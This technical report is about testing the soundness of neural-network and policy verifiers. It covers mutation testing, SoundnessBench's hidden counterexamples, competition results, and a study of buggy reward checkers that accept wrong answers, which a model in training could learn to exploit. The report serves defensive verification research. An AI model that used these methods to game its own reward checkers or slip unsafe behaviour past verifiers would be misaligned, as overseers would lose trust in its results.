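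Suppose the specification requires only that the tank stay below 100 degrees, and a mutation operator raises the heating threshold from 90 to each whole number from 91 to 99. A policy with threshold T heats only when the tank is at T − 1 degrees or lower, and each heating step adds 3 degrees, so the temperature never exceeds T + 2. Policies with thresholds up to 97 are therefore safe, because the tank never exceeds 99 degrees. The table compares a sound verifier with a faulty one that checks only the first 8 steps and then returns "verified".

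| Policy | What happens in W | Sound verifier | Verifier that stops at 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat below 91, 92, … 97 (seven mutants) | Peaks at 93 to 99 degrees | Verified | Verified |
| Heat below 98 | Reaches 99 at step 8 and 100 at step 10 | Falsified | Verified |
| Heat below 99 | Reaches 101 at step 7 | Falsified | Falsified |
| Always heat | Reaches 101 at step 7 | Falsified | Falsified |

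The sound verifier correctly rejects the two unsafe threshold mutants and approves the seven safe ones. Its mutation score is only 22 per cent, very poor by the usual standard, because the score counts each approved mutant as a failure. A verifier that wrongly rejected the seven safe mutants as well would score 100 per cent. The safe mutants still belong in the suite, as policies that the verifier should approve.

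The 98-degree mutant is valuable because it reveals a verifier that stops early, which neither "always heat" nor the 99-degree mutant does. From step 5, its temperature goes 95, 98, 96, 99, 97, 100. At 98 degrees on step 6 it cools instead of heating, so it needs two more rounds to reach the limit. The faulty verifier stops at 99 and approves it. The other two policies produce the same temperatures as each other until they break the specification, so running both teaches the testers almost nothing extra about this fault.

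The 98-degree mutant exposes the fault because it violates the specification late. Crude policies can expose it too. If the specification also forbids temperatures below 60, "never heat" breaks it at step 11, and the faulty verifier will wrongly approve that policy as well. But testers can't count on a crude policy failing late. A policy close to the boundary between safe and unsafe often takes longer to cause harm, so it is more likely to expose the fault.

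With this operator, every threshold above 97 causes overheating by step 10. A verifier that checks only the first 12 steps would therefore reject every unsafe mutant in the table, even though it would be unsound for any policy that overheats after step 12.

The size of a change is a poor guide to whether the mutant should be labeled unsafe. Swapping the two leaves of the tank's decision tree changes the policy much more than raising the threshold by 8 degrees does. It reverses every decision, so the policy heats at 90 degrees or above and otherwise stays off. The mutant still can't overheat the tank, because the tank starts at 80 degrees and the heater never turns on. If the world model also allowed a starting temperature of 90, the same mutant would heat without stopping. The label therefore depends on the world model and the specification as well as the policy, and testers should check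 it again if the model or the specification changes.

For the tank, the testers can label every policy by running it until its temperatures repeat. In a larger system, they may be able to run each mutant from only a sample of starting points. If a run breaks the specification, the mutant is unsafe. If no run does, the mutant stays unlabelled unless the testers have a separate argument that it is safe. This biases the "unsafe" set towards mutants whose violations appear in ordinary simulation, and those are probably easier for a verifier to reject as well. Mutants with rare violations are more likely to stay unlabelled.

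Labelling hundreds of mutants before the test takes a lot of work. Testers can reduce this work by labelling a core suite in advance, running the remaining mutants without labels, and then examining only those that the verifier approved or couldn't decide. The rejected mutants need less attention, since a counterexample that replays is evidence that the mutant is unsafe. The person who examines the others should not know the verdicts, for the same reason that testers write the pass rule before seeing the results. Mixing in some rejected mutants would help hide the verdicts.

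Mutants can be hard to label when the policy is an AI agent built on a language model. *AgentAssay*, a 2026 paper on testing such agents, defines a mutant as an agent with exactly one component changed, such as its prompt, tools or underlying model. One of the paper's mutation operators replaces an instruction word with a synonym, for example "summarize" with "condense", and most of these mutants are presumably harmless.

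*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) uses harsher operators on an airline's customer-service agent. One deletes the rule about cancelling within 24 hours, and another changes "cannot" to "can". A programmed check and a judge each graded 488 of the resulting conversations, and they agreed on only 75 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.21. When two graders disagree this often, a label from either one alone is weak evidence that a verifier's approval was false.

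### "Killed" in earlier work on learned policies

Reusing mutants reported as killed in earlier research on reinforcement learning would be a mistake, because "killed" has a different meaning there. In *μPRL*, one of the most careful of these studies, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) searched 2,787 online posts and code changes for faults that developers had really made, derived 15 operators from them, and built eight into a tool. The operators change settings such as how long the policy trains, or how heavily it weighs future rewards against immediate ones.

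Thomas and colleagues then trained ten normal policies and ten mutants for each setting they studied, paired by random seed. They ran both policies in each pair on a set of starting situations and counted the failures. They considered a mutant killed if, in at least half of the pairs, it failed more often than the normal policy and Fisher's exact test, a standard statistical test, gave a probability below 5 per cent of a difference this large arising by chance. They left out pairs in which the mutant failed less often, since a mutation can improve a weak policy.

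"Killed" therefore means a detectable drop in performance, which is the right measure for grading test situations but doesn't prove a safety violation. Suppose a mutant fails from 3 of 50 starting points and the original from none. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.24, so the mutant survives, even though those three failures prove it unsafe if the specification forbids any failure. If the original instead fails 5 times and the mutant 20 times, the mutant is killed, but the original is also unsafe under that specification. A failed task also need not be dangerous, since a spacecraft that hovers and never lands doesn't hit anything.

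The kill rate also depends heavily on the starting situations. In a simulated lunar landing task with PPO, a common training algorithm, the average was 8 per cent with easy starts and 73 per cent with starts chosen to provoke failures. A mutant that survived the easy starts may never have been tested on a difficult one, so its survival is poor evidence that it is safe.

Tambon and colleagues found that the statistical definition of a killed mutant also matters. They added noise to the reward of policies that learned to balance a pole on a cart. For one training algorithm, the mutant was not killed under a pair-by-pair comparison of average rewards, because it did clearly worse in only 25 per cent of pairs. With the same trained policies and environment, it was killed under a test that compared the rewards of all the policies at once.

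Testers can still use mutants from this research if they relabel them with the safety specification. Thomas and colleagues also took a precaution worth copying. They removed a mutant as trivial if it failed, on average, in more than 90 per cent of the situations where the original succeeded, because such mutants raise the score without separating good tests from bad ones. A rejection test should keep a few of them, since a verifier that approves one has a serious problem, but rejecting a thousand is little more informative than rejecting ten.

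### Mutants that expose a weak specification

The best evidence that mutation finds empty approvals comes from software. Amaral and colleagues applied their 40 operators to 794 Dafny programs that the verifier had already approved, and produced 118,458 mutants. The verifier failed to prove 64.6 per cent of them, which count as killed, and approved 25.7 per cent. The other mutants were either invalid programs (9.3 per cent) or timed out (0.4 per cent). The mutation score, which is the share killed after leaving out these last two groups, averaged 82 per cent per program. Pooling all the mutants gives a lower figure, about 72 per cent, because the average counts a program with few mutants as much as one with thousands.

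It is hard to tell from these rates alone how many specifications were weak. Of the 30,459 mutants that the verifier approved, 19,424 were in parts of the code with no stated requirement on the result. To investigate the others, Amaral and colleagues picked 24 files at random and examined all 284 approved mutants in those files' methods that had a stated requirement.

Of the 284 mutants, 157 were equivalent to the original program, 77 revealed real weaknesses in the specifications, and 50 were inconclusive. The 77 came from five weak specifications, or about one weak specification for every 241 lines of code. After these specifications were strengthened, the verifier rejected all 77.

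One of the five described a method that inserts a value into a binary search tree, a structure that keeps data in order. The specification required the result to be a valid tree but didn't require it to contain the new value, so a method that did nothing would satisfy it. A safety specification for a controller can easily have the same gap if it lists the states to avoid but omits the protective action the controller must take.

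Judging by these results, the method seems promising but hard to automate fully. All the programs had passed formal verification, and mutation still found a weak specification in five of the 24 files. But more than half of the approved mutants examined were harmless, so a rejection test that treated every approved mutant as a false approval would fail many good verifiers. The examination took one person eight hours, or about 1.7 minutes per mutant. At that rate, examining all 11,035 surviving mutants in methods with a stated requirement would take more than 300 hours. The files averaged only 50 lines, and four of the five weak specifications were in programs that language models had generated for another study, so industrial software may have a different rate of weak specifications.

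When time is short, a high survival rate among an operator's mutants is a poor reason to start with that operator, because it can just mean that the operator makes a lot of changes that don't matter. One operator swaps the code between the cases of a multi-way choice, and 364 of its 369 mutants survived, but in the sample it revealed none of the five weaknesses. The most productive operator replaces an expression with a fixed value. Only 23 per cent of its mutants survived, but it produced so many that 15 of the 77 useful mutants came from it.

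Testers can also mutate a program's outputs instead of the program itself, which is how *SpecRL* gets its wrong outputs. For a policy, they could take a record of a safe run, change the tank's temperature to 101 at some step, and check that S rules out the record. This avoids equivalent mutants, since a deterministic program can't produce two different outputs from the same input.

One of the paper's examples is a method that searches a list for a name and reports "found" or "not found". The original specification required only that the name be in the list when the method reports "found", so a method that always reported "not found" would satisfy it. Of eight wrong outputs, this specification rejected the two that reported "found" for a missing name and accepted the six that reported "not found" for a name in the list. An AI-written specification that also covered the first position in the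 list rejected five of the eight. A third specification, which required "found" if the name was anywhere in the list and "not found" otherwise, rejected all eight.

AI models did poorly at writing specifications this precise. On 232 programs with 2,913 wrong outputs, a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained for the task wrote specifications that rejected 24.3 per cent of the wrong outputs on average in a single attempt. Specifications from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model that newer ones have since overtaken, rejected 19.6 per cent. With eight attempts, the rates rose to 27.0 and 26.3 per cent, which nearly closed the gap. The researchers had an AI model choose wrong outputs that a weak specification was likely to accept, so these rates don't show what share of all mistakes the specifications would catch.

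A high rejection rate can also be misleading. In an experiment with a smaller model, the researchers stopped rewarding it for specifications that the verifier could prove about the correct program. Its rejection rate rose from 22.2 to 29.4 per cent, but it produced fewer provable specifications than before reinforcement learning. A specification that rejects more wrong results isn't better if it also rejects correct ones, or if the verifier can't use it.

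A third approach is to mutate the specification. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), Maji gave two AI models the same descriptions of who may join a clinical trial. One model wrote a formal rule in Dafny, and the other separately wrote a program to decide eligibility. If the verifier proved that the program matched the rule, Maji made altered copies of the rule's logic. Some copies shifted an age limit or reversed a comparison, and others made everyone or no one eligible. The rule passed if the verifier rejected every copy.

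Maji tried four pairings of models on 96 trial documents. In total, 142 of 144 rules passed, with pairings scoring 54 of 54, 33 of 33, 43 of 44 and 12 of 13. Only one of the two failures involved distinguishing a rule from its mutants. That rule was so strict that nobody could satisfy it, so the mutant that makes nobody eligible would mean the same as the original, and the verifier should not reject it. In the other case, a separate check found before any mutation that the program called the first model's rule instead of working out eligibility itself.

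This near-perfect record is less impressive than it looks. In an earlier version of the experiment, Maji gave both models the same list of facts already extracted from each document. The verifier approved 50 of 52 programs on the first attempt and rejected every mutant, but the shared list left the models no chance to disagree about what the document meant. When two copies of the same model read the original text independently, they agreed on only 59.3 per cent of the documents that Maji could evaluate.

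For one trial, the first reading required participants to be 18 or over, and the second required them to be under 18. If both models had mistakenly produced the second reading, the rule could still have passed the mutation check. One of its altered copies would have required participants to be 18 or over, and the verifier would have rejected that copy even though it was the correct rule. Someone would have had to check the trial's own description to notice the error.

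## Building unsafe policies that are hard to reject

A verifier can reject every crude policy and every mutant without running the code that produces proofs. Many neural network verifiers first run a quick search for a violation and attempt a proof only if the search finds nothing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes how the verifier NNV tries a fixed number of simulated inputs before it computes any bounds. Ladner and colleagues describe the same order in SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that entered the 2026 competition.

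This order makes sense in everyday use because searching takes little compute and a single violation proves a policy unsafe. In a rejection test, however, it can hide a broken proof engine. Suppose a tank verifier simulates 12 steps and, if it finds no violation, passes the policy to a proof engine with a bug that makes it always return "verified". The simulation catches "always heat" at step 7, the 98-degree thermostat at step 10 and "never heat" at step 11. The proof engine approves the two safe thermostats. The verifier judges every policy in the first suite correctly, even though its proof engine never received an unsafe one.

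Mutation doesn't solve this problem, because the mutants that testers can label unsafe are mostly those that fail in ordinary simulation. To test the proof engine, testers need policies with violations that the search doesn't find.

For the tank, the testers can write an unsafe policy by hand. A policy may depend on the whole history, so it can follow the 90-degree rule for 1,000 steps and then heat without stopping. The tank is at 90 degrees at step 1,000 and reaches 102 at step 1,004. The 12-step simulation detects no violation, and the broken proof engine approves the policy. The testers know this approval is wrong because they planted the violation.

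### Two search problems

In a larger system, testers may need a computer to search for unsafe policies. They can search for the policy that does the most harm, or for a harmful policy that the verifier is likely to approve.

Let h(π, W) be the testers' own measure of the harm that policy π does in world model W, such as the highest temperature the tank reaches. The first search problem is:

maximise h(π, W) over all policies π

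Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce an unsafe policy if harm is the reward. This mainly tests the world model, W. If the worst policy found does less harm than people know to be possible, W probably leaves something out. For example, the faulty tank model stops the temperature at 95 degrees, so no policy can break the 100-degree limit. However, a weak search can also miss harm that W does contain.

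If the search finds a very harmful policy, the testers submit it to the verifier. If the verifier approves it, either the specification or the verifier has a fault. But the worst policy is often the easiest to reject, so it is a poor test of the proof engine.

The second search problem is:

maximise the probability that the verifier approves π, subject to h(π, W) ≥ H

H is the level of harm the testers consider unacceptable. If h measures harm independently of the specification S, the search may find a gap in S, which is probably easier to exploit than a bug in the proof code. Testers who want to probe the verifier itself should therefore count only violations of S as harm. If the verifier then approves an unsafe policy, either it has a fault or it checked the wrong policy.

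This problem is hard to solve directly. A verdict doesn't show how close the verifier came to approving a policy, so it can't guide the search for a better one. Each verdict can also take minutes. In SoundnessBench, Zhou and colleagues avoided both difficulties by aiming for violations that are hard to find, as a rough substitute for aiming for policies that are likely to be approved.

### How SoundnessBench hides a violation

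SoundnessBench tests whether classifiers are robust. It contains no policies that act over time and no world model in which actions have consequences.

Each instance consists of a trained network, an input x₀ with its correct label, and a radius ε. The verifier must decide whether the network gives that label to every input whose coordinates are each within ε of x₀'s. A counterexample is any input in this range that the network labels wrongly.

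Zhou and colleagues built the instances in four steps.

For each network, they generated 20 random inputs with random labels and made sure the boxes did not overlap. For ten of these inputs, they chose a counterexample in advance by moving every number up or down by 98 to 100 per cent of ε. This point therefore lies near a corner of the box, which has about 34 million corners when the input has 25 numbers.

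The network has to label the planted point wrongly and the rest of the box correctly. These aims conflict, so the training loss has one part for each. The first part, for the planted point, is max(0, c − w + 0.01), where c is the network's score for the correct label and w is its score for the chosen wrong label. Once the wrong label leads by 0.01, this part is zero and no longer changes the network.

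Without this small margin, a standard classification loss would keep increasing the wrong label's lead, and Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead made the counterexample easier for attacks to find. Across four trial settings, networks trained without the margin averaged between 0 and 1.2 hidden counterexamples out of ten, while those trained with it averaged between 5.8 and 10.

**Training everything else.** The second part of the loss uses adversarial training. In every round, an attack searches each box for inputs the network gets wrong, and training then corrects those errors. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point and repeatedly shifts the input in the direction that most weakens the correct label, while keeping it inside the box. It then repeats the process from other random points.

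Correcting the network at one point often undid an earlier correction elsewhere, and training had trouble converging. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept a sliding window of the perturbations from the last 300 rounds and trained on all of them together. The trial networks had no hidden counterexamples with a window of one or ten rounds. They averaged between 3.6 and 8 hidden counterexamples with a window of 100 rounds, and between 5.8 and 10 with 300.

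**Filtering.** After training, Zhou and colleagues searched the boxes again with stronger attacks. They used PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, compared with at most 150 restarts and 150 steps during training, and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. All 260 planted points had become real mistakes, and 206 of them survived the filter.

The surviving mistakes occupy very little space. In two networks that the researchers examined, moving the planted input by an average of 0.00026 or 0.00073 was enough to restore the correct label. The boxes in those networks extend 0.5 and 0.2 in each direction, so a search can easily miss the mistake.

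Testers could instead switch off the quick search and send easy violations straight to the proof engine. This is worth trying, but narrow violations are also better at revealing small bugs. For example, a tank verifier that underestimates every temperature by 1 degree will still reject "always heat", because the temperature keeps rising, but it will approve the 98-degree thermostat, which peaks at exactly 100.

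The finished benchmark has 26 small networks across nine architectures, 206 instances with hidden counterexamples, and 260 regular instances with nothing planted. The regular instances prevent developers from assuming that every instance contains a violation. Attacks found no violation in the regular instances, but nobody has proved that none exists, so a verifier's failure to approve one is not necessarily an error.

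The networks take only 10 to 75 numbers as input. Zhou and colleagues kept them small because larger ones would make verifiers time out or fail to run, and neither result would expose a false approval.

### What the hidden counterexamples exposed

Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per instance. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two settings each, which differ in how the verifier splits a hard problem into smaller ones. The numbers of false approvals below follow from the percentages they published.

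| Verifier | False approvals on planted instances | Type of network affected | Regular average-pooling instances "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, two settings | 10 and 7 of 206 | Average pooling | 75% and 70%, probably unsound |
| NeuralSAT, two settings | 10 and 4 of 206 | Average pooling | 75% and 70%, probably unsound |
| Marabou 2023 | 29 of 206 | Tanh and vision transformer | 0% |
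| Marabou 2024 | 0 of 186 | None | 0% |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | None | 0% |

The last two tools ran on 20 fewer instances because they do not support vision transformers, an architecture first developed for images. Tanh is a simple function that a network can apply between its layers.

The α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT errors had the same cause. Both tools compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which mishandled average-pooling layers. Such a layer slides a small window across its input and replaces the contents with their average. The library's code treated the window as always moving by exactly its own width. In SoundnessBench's networks the window moves by a different distance, so the library computed wrong bounds without warning. The library's developers used the benchmark's test cases to help fix the bug.

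Comparing the two tools would have been a poor way to find this bug, because both could make the same mistake. SuperSimple now uses the library too. The bug also shows why a suite needs several networks for each type of layer. Three average-pooling networks had planted instances that remained after filtering. Both tools wrongly approved instances in two of these networks, but neither approved any of the ten instances in the third.

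The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, but its developers suspect the way it interacts with Gurobi, an external optimisation program. In the networks where Marabou gave false approvals, it gave them often, approving all ten planted instances in one tanh network and 19 of the 20 in the vision transformers.

PyRAT and both versions of Marabou wrongly approved none of the planted average-pooling instances, but they also proved none of the 40 regular ones. A tool that never completes a proof for a type of network can't give a false one, so these results provide almost no evidence about whether the tools' proofs for that type would be sound. The same applies to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on the vision transformers, where neither proved any regular instance.

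PyRAT's results are more informative on networks it can handle. On fully connected networks with four hidden layers, it proved 45 per cent of the regular instances, but neither approved any planted instance nor found a planted counterexample. The same was true across all 186 planted instances it supports. Under the pass rule proposed earlier, this leaves the test unfinished, though it is better than a false approval.

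### How later verifiers fared

SoundnessBench joined VNN-COMP in 2025 with 50 instances, all containing a violation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists results for three tools. α,β-CROWN falsified all 50. NeuralSAT falsified 30 and declared 12 verified. CORA falsified none and declared 18 verified.

This is a big change for α,β-CROWN, which had found less than 4 per cent of the hidden counterexamples on the original benchmark's plain convolutional networks. Those networks use the same types of layer as the 2025 edition. At least one leading tool could now find this kind of violation routinely, although the other two could not.

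The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, whose public description states that every instance contains a violation. Any team that knows this can set its tool to search longer for counterexamples. If the quick search found all 50 counterexamples, the proof engine never ran, and the perfect score doesn't show whether the engine's proofs are sound.

The 30 false approvals are more interesting because NeuralSAT and CORA would have looked faultless on SAT ReLU alone, where both solved all 100 instances in the same competition. Violations in that benchmark, which is built from logical formulas, seem much easier to find. PyRAT found all 50 of them but proved only nine of the 50 safe instances.

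Rounding makes it hard to judge how serious the 30 approvals are. The organisers scored the competition twice. One set of scores accepted a counterexample only if it fully violated the specification when they reran it, and the other allowed a miss of up to one millionth. The 30 approvals earned points as correct under exact scoring, but each lost 150 points with the tolerance. The counterexamples that α,β-CROWN submitted for these instances presumably fell just short of a violation on the organisers' machines.

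The organisers relied on counterexamples that the tools submitted. The planted counterexamples might have settled the question if they violated the specification by more than any rounding error. In a rejection test, testers should replay the planted counterexample on the hardware that the verifier will use.

The two scoring methods also give very different totals for the competition's main track. These totals combine incorrect verdicts with missing counterexamples:

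| Tool | Exact scoring | With tolerance | Part of the tolerance total from SoundnessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN and nnenum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox distorts the overall count of wrong results. It estimates a network's range from samples, and its developer describes its "verified" results as unsound. The other tools had 7 wrong results with exact scoring and 58 with the tolerance. SoundnessBench, one of 16 benchmarks in the track, accounts for 30 of the 58.

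The 2026 competition included a new edition of this benchmark, with two networks and 60 instances. That year's error totals cover all benchmarks, so they don't show how often hidden counterexamples caused a false approval. Under a new rule, near-misses also don't count against a tool that claimed a proof. Hidden violations tend to be narrow, so the rule could leave some false approvals on this benchmark uncounted.

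Independent tests of soundness also become more important when AI writes the verifier, because people may have examined less of its code closely. AI-written verifiers can already compete with established ones. Vibecheck came second in 2026, and its developers made it in two months using an AI coding tool, mostly with the model Claude Opus 4.8.

Newer attacks can also find counterexamples that were once hidden, so Zhou and colleagues advise retesting them whenever a verifier adopts a new attack. If the attack finds them, the networks need retraining with that attack instead of PGD. Testers can do the same with a suite of hidden-violation policies by running the verifier's quick search alone after every upgrade. Any policy whose violation the search finds no longer tests the proof engine, but it can stay in the suite as an easy case.

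### Searching against the checker itself

Some checkers are fast enough for a search to query them directly. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tried this with the kind of program that grades a language model's answers during training. The model gets a reward whenever the program accepts an answer, so training is itself a search for answers the program will accept. These programs test individual answers and don't prove anything about a policy. But if one accepts wrong answers, the model can learn to produce them, much as a search for approved policies can find a verifier's bugs.

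Ray wrote a buggy and a strict version of each of three checkers. The buggy mathematics checker accepts the first number anywhere in the answer. The buggy checker for tool calls, which are structured requests a model sends to other software, looks for the required fields but ignores their values. The buggy code checker runs only the tests the programmer can see, and accepts a program that merely prints the expected result.

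Over ten runs, the buggy checkers accepted 83.2 per cent of the wrong mathematical answers, 86.9 per cent of the wrong tool calls and 55.7 per cent of the wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none.

These figures are weak evidence about checkers in general, because Ray chose both the bugs and the wrong answers. In a related experiment, Ray repaired the tool-call checker one step at a time, and the number of false approvals fell from 437 out of 500 to 374, 187, 124, 62 and finally 0. Every drop is close to a multiple of 62, which suggests that each repair dealt with one or more whole categories of wrong answer, and that the original percentage mostly reflects how many categories Ray included. Ray also cautions that the strict checkers are only a stand-in for correctness, and that their result of zero applies only to these cases.

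Ray then gave some of the answers to existing software. The tool math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right number in the text but did not present it properly as the final answer, so whether this is a bug depends on what the developer wants to accept. A checker based on the mathematics library SymPy accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 correct ones.

A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it couldn't parse any of them, so it never checked their contents. The tools that approved no average-pooling network had the same problem, so Ray reports how many cases each tool could parse.

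The search results are more useful for building a rejection test. Ray took wrong answers that the buggy checkers had accepted and altered them further. After one round, the share of cases that the buggy checker accepted and the strict one rejected rose to 100 per cent in all three domains, from 51 per cent in mathematics, 89 per cent in tool calls and 53 per cent in code. On the mathematics checker, a search given only the verdicts found an accepted wrong answer within two queries in 94 of 100 attempts, and within four in all 100.

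Another search optimised only for approval, without using the strict checker's verdicts. The buggy mathematics checker gave the resulting answers an average reward of 0.97 out of 1, while the strict checker accepted only 15 per cent of them. When the strict checker supplied the rewards, both figures were 76 per cent.

These experiments did not use a language model. The searches were over small sets of prepared answers, many of which exploited the bugs, so a few queries were enough. A search through neural network policies would have far more options and much slower feedback. If a verifier takes 100 seconds to reach each verdict, a single machine can run only 864 queries a day.

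The adaptive method still seems worth borrowing. Once testers find one false approval, they can make small changes to that policy, check that each version is still harmful, and submit them. This should take less work than starting a new search, and it will show whether the verifier wrongly approves one odd policy or a whole family of them.

### Policies that act over many steps

No published benchmark appears to hide violations in policies that act over many steps. The design proposed below adapts SoundnessBench's method, and nobody has yet shown that it works.

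The world model first needs to allow more than one possible run for each policy. If the tank always starts at 80 degrees and nothing else varies, each policy produces a single run, and anyone can find the violation by simulating for long enough. Suppose instead that someone may draw hot water at any step, cooling the tank by one extra degree, and that the policy can see when this happens. There are then 1,048,576 possible patterns of draws over the first 20 steps.

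The testers pick one pattern of events for the first 20 steps and keep it secret. Their policy follows the 90-degree rule, but if the first 20 steps match the pattern, it heats continuously from then on. The tank will overheat after that pattern and no other. If a simulation chooses each step's event by a coin toss, 1,000 runs have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the violation. A sound verifier that analyses the policy's code can do much better, because it can find the condition and check what happens when it holds.

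For a neural network policy, the testers would have to train the violation into the network. The first part of the loss would reward the harmful action, by a small margin, at each step of the planted run. An attack would search for other sequences of events that lead to harm, and the second part of the loss would train the policy to act safely in those. A sliding window would keep earlier sequences in the training data. The testers would then run stronger attacks and discard policies whose violations were too easy to find.

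An unsafe policy is likely to be harder to train than a classifier. A policy's action changes the state in which it makes its next decision, so a correction at one step can move the planted run away from harm. The testers would have to replay the full run during training, since checking each decision separately could miss this.

Rounding errors are also a bigger problem in longer runs because they can build up, so a policy that causes harm on one machine might narrowly avoid it on another. A larger margin would make the label more reliable but also make the violation easier to find. Short runs are probably the best place to start.

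The networks would have to be small too. As far as the results show, none of the tools Zhou and colleagues tested could soundly prove even one regular tanh instance, and the inputs in those instances had at most 75 numbers. The suite should therefore include policies with the same architecture that the testers have proved safe by an independent method. If the verifier can't approve any of them, its failure to approve the harmful ones is weak evidence that its proofs are sound.

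The cersyve benchmark from VNN-COMP 2025 suggests a simpler way to cover long runs. Each of its networks combines a control policy, the system's dynamics and a safety certificate, which marks out a set of supposedly safe states. The verifier checks that every state in the set meets the safety constraint and that one step of the policy from any of these states stays in the set. If both are true, a run that starts in the set stays safe for any number of steps. For the tank's 90-degree thermostat, the range from 80 to 92 degrees is a valid certificate.

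Testers could plant one state from which the policy leaves the certified set. SoundnessBench plants misclassified inputs in a similar way, but attacks here would have to search the whole range of states, not just a small box.

The testers would need extra evidence before labelling the policy unsafe, because a policy can be safe even if its certificate is wrong. With the certificate "from 80 to 91 degrees", the thermostat leaves the certified set when it heats the tank from 89 to 92, but the tank never reaches 100. They would have to show that the system can reach the planted state from a permitted start, and then follow the run until it breaks the specification.

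## When the verifier approves an unsafe policy: diagnosis, repair and retesting

A verifier that returns "verified" for a known-unsafe policy fails the rejection test. Any of the four faults described earlier could be responsible: the verifier checked the wrong policy, the world model W can't represent the harm, the specification S doesn't rule it out, or the verifier has a bug. Testers can usually identify which fault to repair from a single harmful run, a record of the starting state, events and actions that lead to the harm. For "always heat", this run is seven heating steps from 80 degrees, which bring the water to 101.

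### The diagnosis, in order

1. Did the verifier check the policy that the testers submitted? If not, the fault is in the loading step.
2. Does the harm appear when the testers replay the run in W? If not, the model is at fault.
3. Does the replayed run violate S? If not, the specification is at fault.
4. If the right policy breaks S in W and the verdict is still "verified", the verifier is at fault.

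The order matters because each step relies on the ones before it. If the verifier loaded a different policy, a replay of "always heat" can't explain the verdict. Until the harm appears in W, nobody can tell whether S would catch it.

For step 1, testers can compare the cryptographic hash of the file they submitted with that of the file the verifier opened. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes. Matching hashes are not enough if other software converts the policy to a new format before verification, so testers should then also give both versions the same observations and compare their actions. For the tank, a single observation of 92 degrees is enough, because "always heat" turns the heater on and last week's 90-degree rule turns it off.

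Steps 2 and 3 need a simulator and a specification checker that share no code with the verifier. Suppose a bug makes the verifier parse "below 100" as "below 1000". If the testers check the replayed run with the verifier's code, the run will seem to satisfy S, and they will blame the specification instead of the bug.

The faulty tank model caps the temperature at 95 degrees. Replaying "always heat" in this model gives 83, 86, 89, 92, 95, 95 and 95, but the temperature at step 7 should be 80 + 7 × 3 = 101 degrees. The harm doesn't appear in the replay, so the model is at fault.

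To repair W, the engineers have to model the water temperature, which keeps rising, separately from the thermometer reading, which stops at 95. The policy receives the reading, while S limits the water temperature. In the repaired W, "always heat" brings the water to 101 degrees, so a sound verifier will reject it.

The repair also changes another policy's label from safe to unsafe, even though the policy's code is the same. "Heat below 97 degrees" was one of the known-safe policies in the first suite. In the repaired model, the thermometer never reads above 95, so the policy never turns the heater off, and the water reaches 101 degrees at step 7.

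**The wrong variable.** Suppose W is accurate and includes a thermostat setting, which the operator has put at 90. The engineer wrote S to require that this setting, rather than the temperature, always stay below 100. The policy "always heat" ignores the setting, and the replay reaches 101 degrees, so the model contains the harm. But the setting is 90 at every step, so the run satisfies S, and the specification is at fault.

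A vacuity check wouldn't catch this mistake, because S does rule something out. It rejects a policy that turns the setting up to 105, even if that policy never heats the water. The repair is to rewrite S so that it limits the water temperature instead of the setting.

The table gives the findings for "always heat" under each kind of fault.

| Fault | Policy the verifier loaded | Temperature at step 7 in W | S on the replayed run |
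|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier opened last week's file | Heat below 90 | Not needed | Not needed |
| Model stops at 95 degrees | Always heat | 95 | Not needed |
| S limits the thermostat setting | Always heat | 101 | Satisfied |
| Verifier searches only six steps | Always heat | 101 | Violated |

If the harm doesn't appear in the model W, the policy's "unsafe" label may be wrong, so the testers should recheck the evidence for it. If an accident report or a more detailed simulator shows the harm, they have good reason to think the model is wrong. If the only evidence is an argument that a planted change ought to be harmful, the argument may be wrong instead.

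If W involves chance, the testers have to replay the same chance events, because a fresh run might end safely. If S allows a small probability of harm, step 3 needs an independent estimate of that probability.

One fault can also hide another. If the tank has both the capped model and the specification about the setting, the verifier will still approve "always heat" after the testers repair the model, so they start again at step 1.

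### A verifier fault that no rival could expose

Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) describe how the annual verifier competition carries out steps 2 and 3 in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. The organisers generally don't know the correct verdicts in advance. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the input from the claimed counterexample, ignore the output the tool reported, and check whether the property fails. A correct verdict earned 10 points that year and an incorrect one lost 150.

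This procedure can't help if no tool finds a counterexample, as happened with the 2023 Marabou result described earlier. The benchmark consisted of vision transformers, and its designers had already removed the instances for which a strong attack found a violation, so competitors were unlikely to find any in the rest.

The scoring couldn't make up for this. If p is the chance that someone refutes a claim of "verified", the claim earns 10(1 − p) − 150p points on average, which is positive whenever p is below 1/16, or about 6 per cent. Nothing suggests that Marabou's developers were guessing, but under these rules a false approval that nobody refutes earns the same 10 points as a correct proof.

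The α,β-CROWN team, which had proposed the benchmark, found the error. According to Brix and colleagues, Marabou first computed bounds on the network's values, then passed the remaining problem to the optimiser Gurobi as constraints describing an input that would break the property. An answer of "infeasible" should have meant that no such input existed, but Gurobi could return it when counterexamples were expected. Marabou's developers were still working on the issue when the competition report came out.

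The 2024 version's clean record on SoundnessBench doesn't show whether they fixed it, because that version didn't support vision transformers.

The same transformer benchmark reappeared in 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that a tool called ACT verified all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN came next with 123. Again, no tool falsified any instance.

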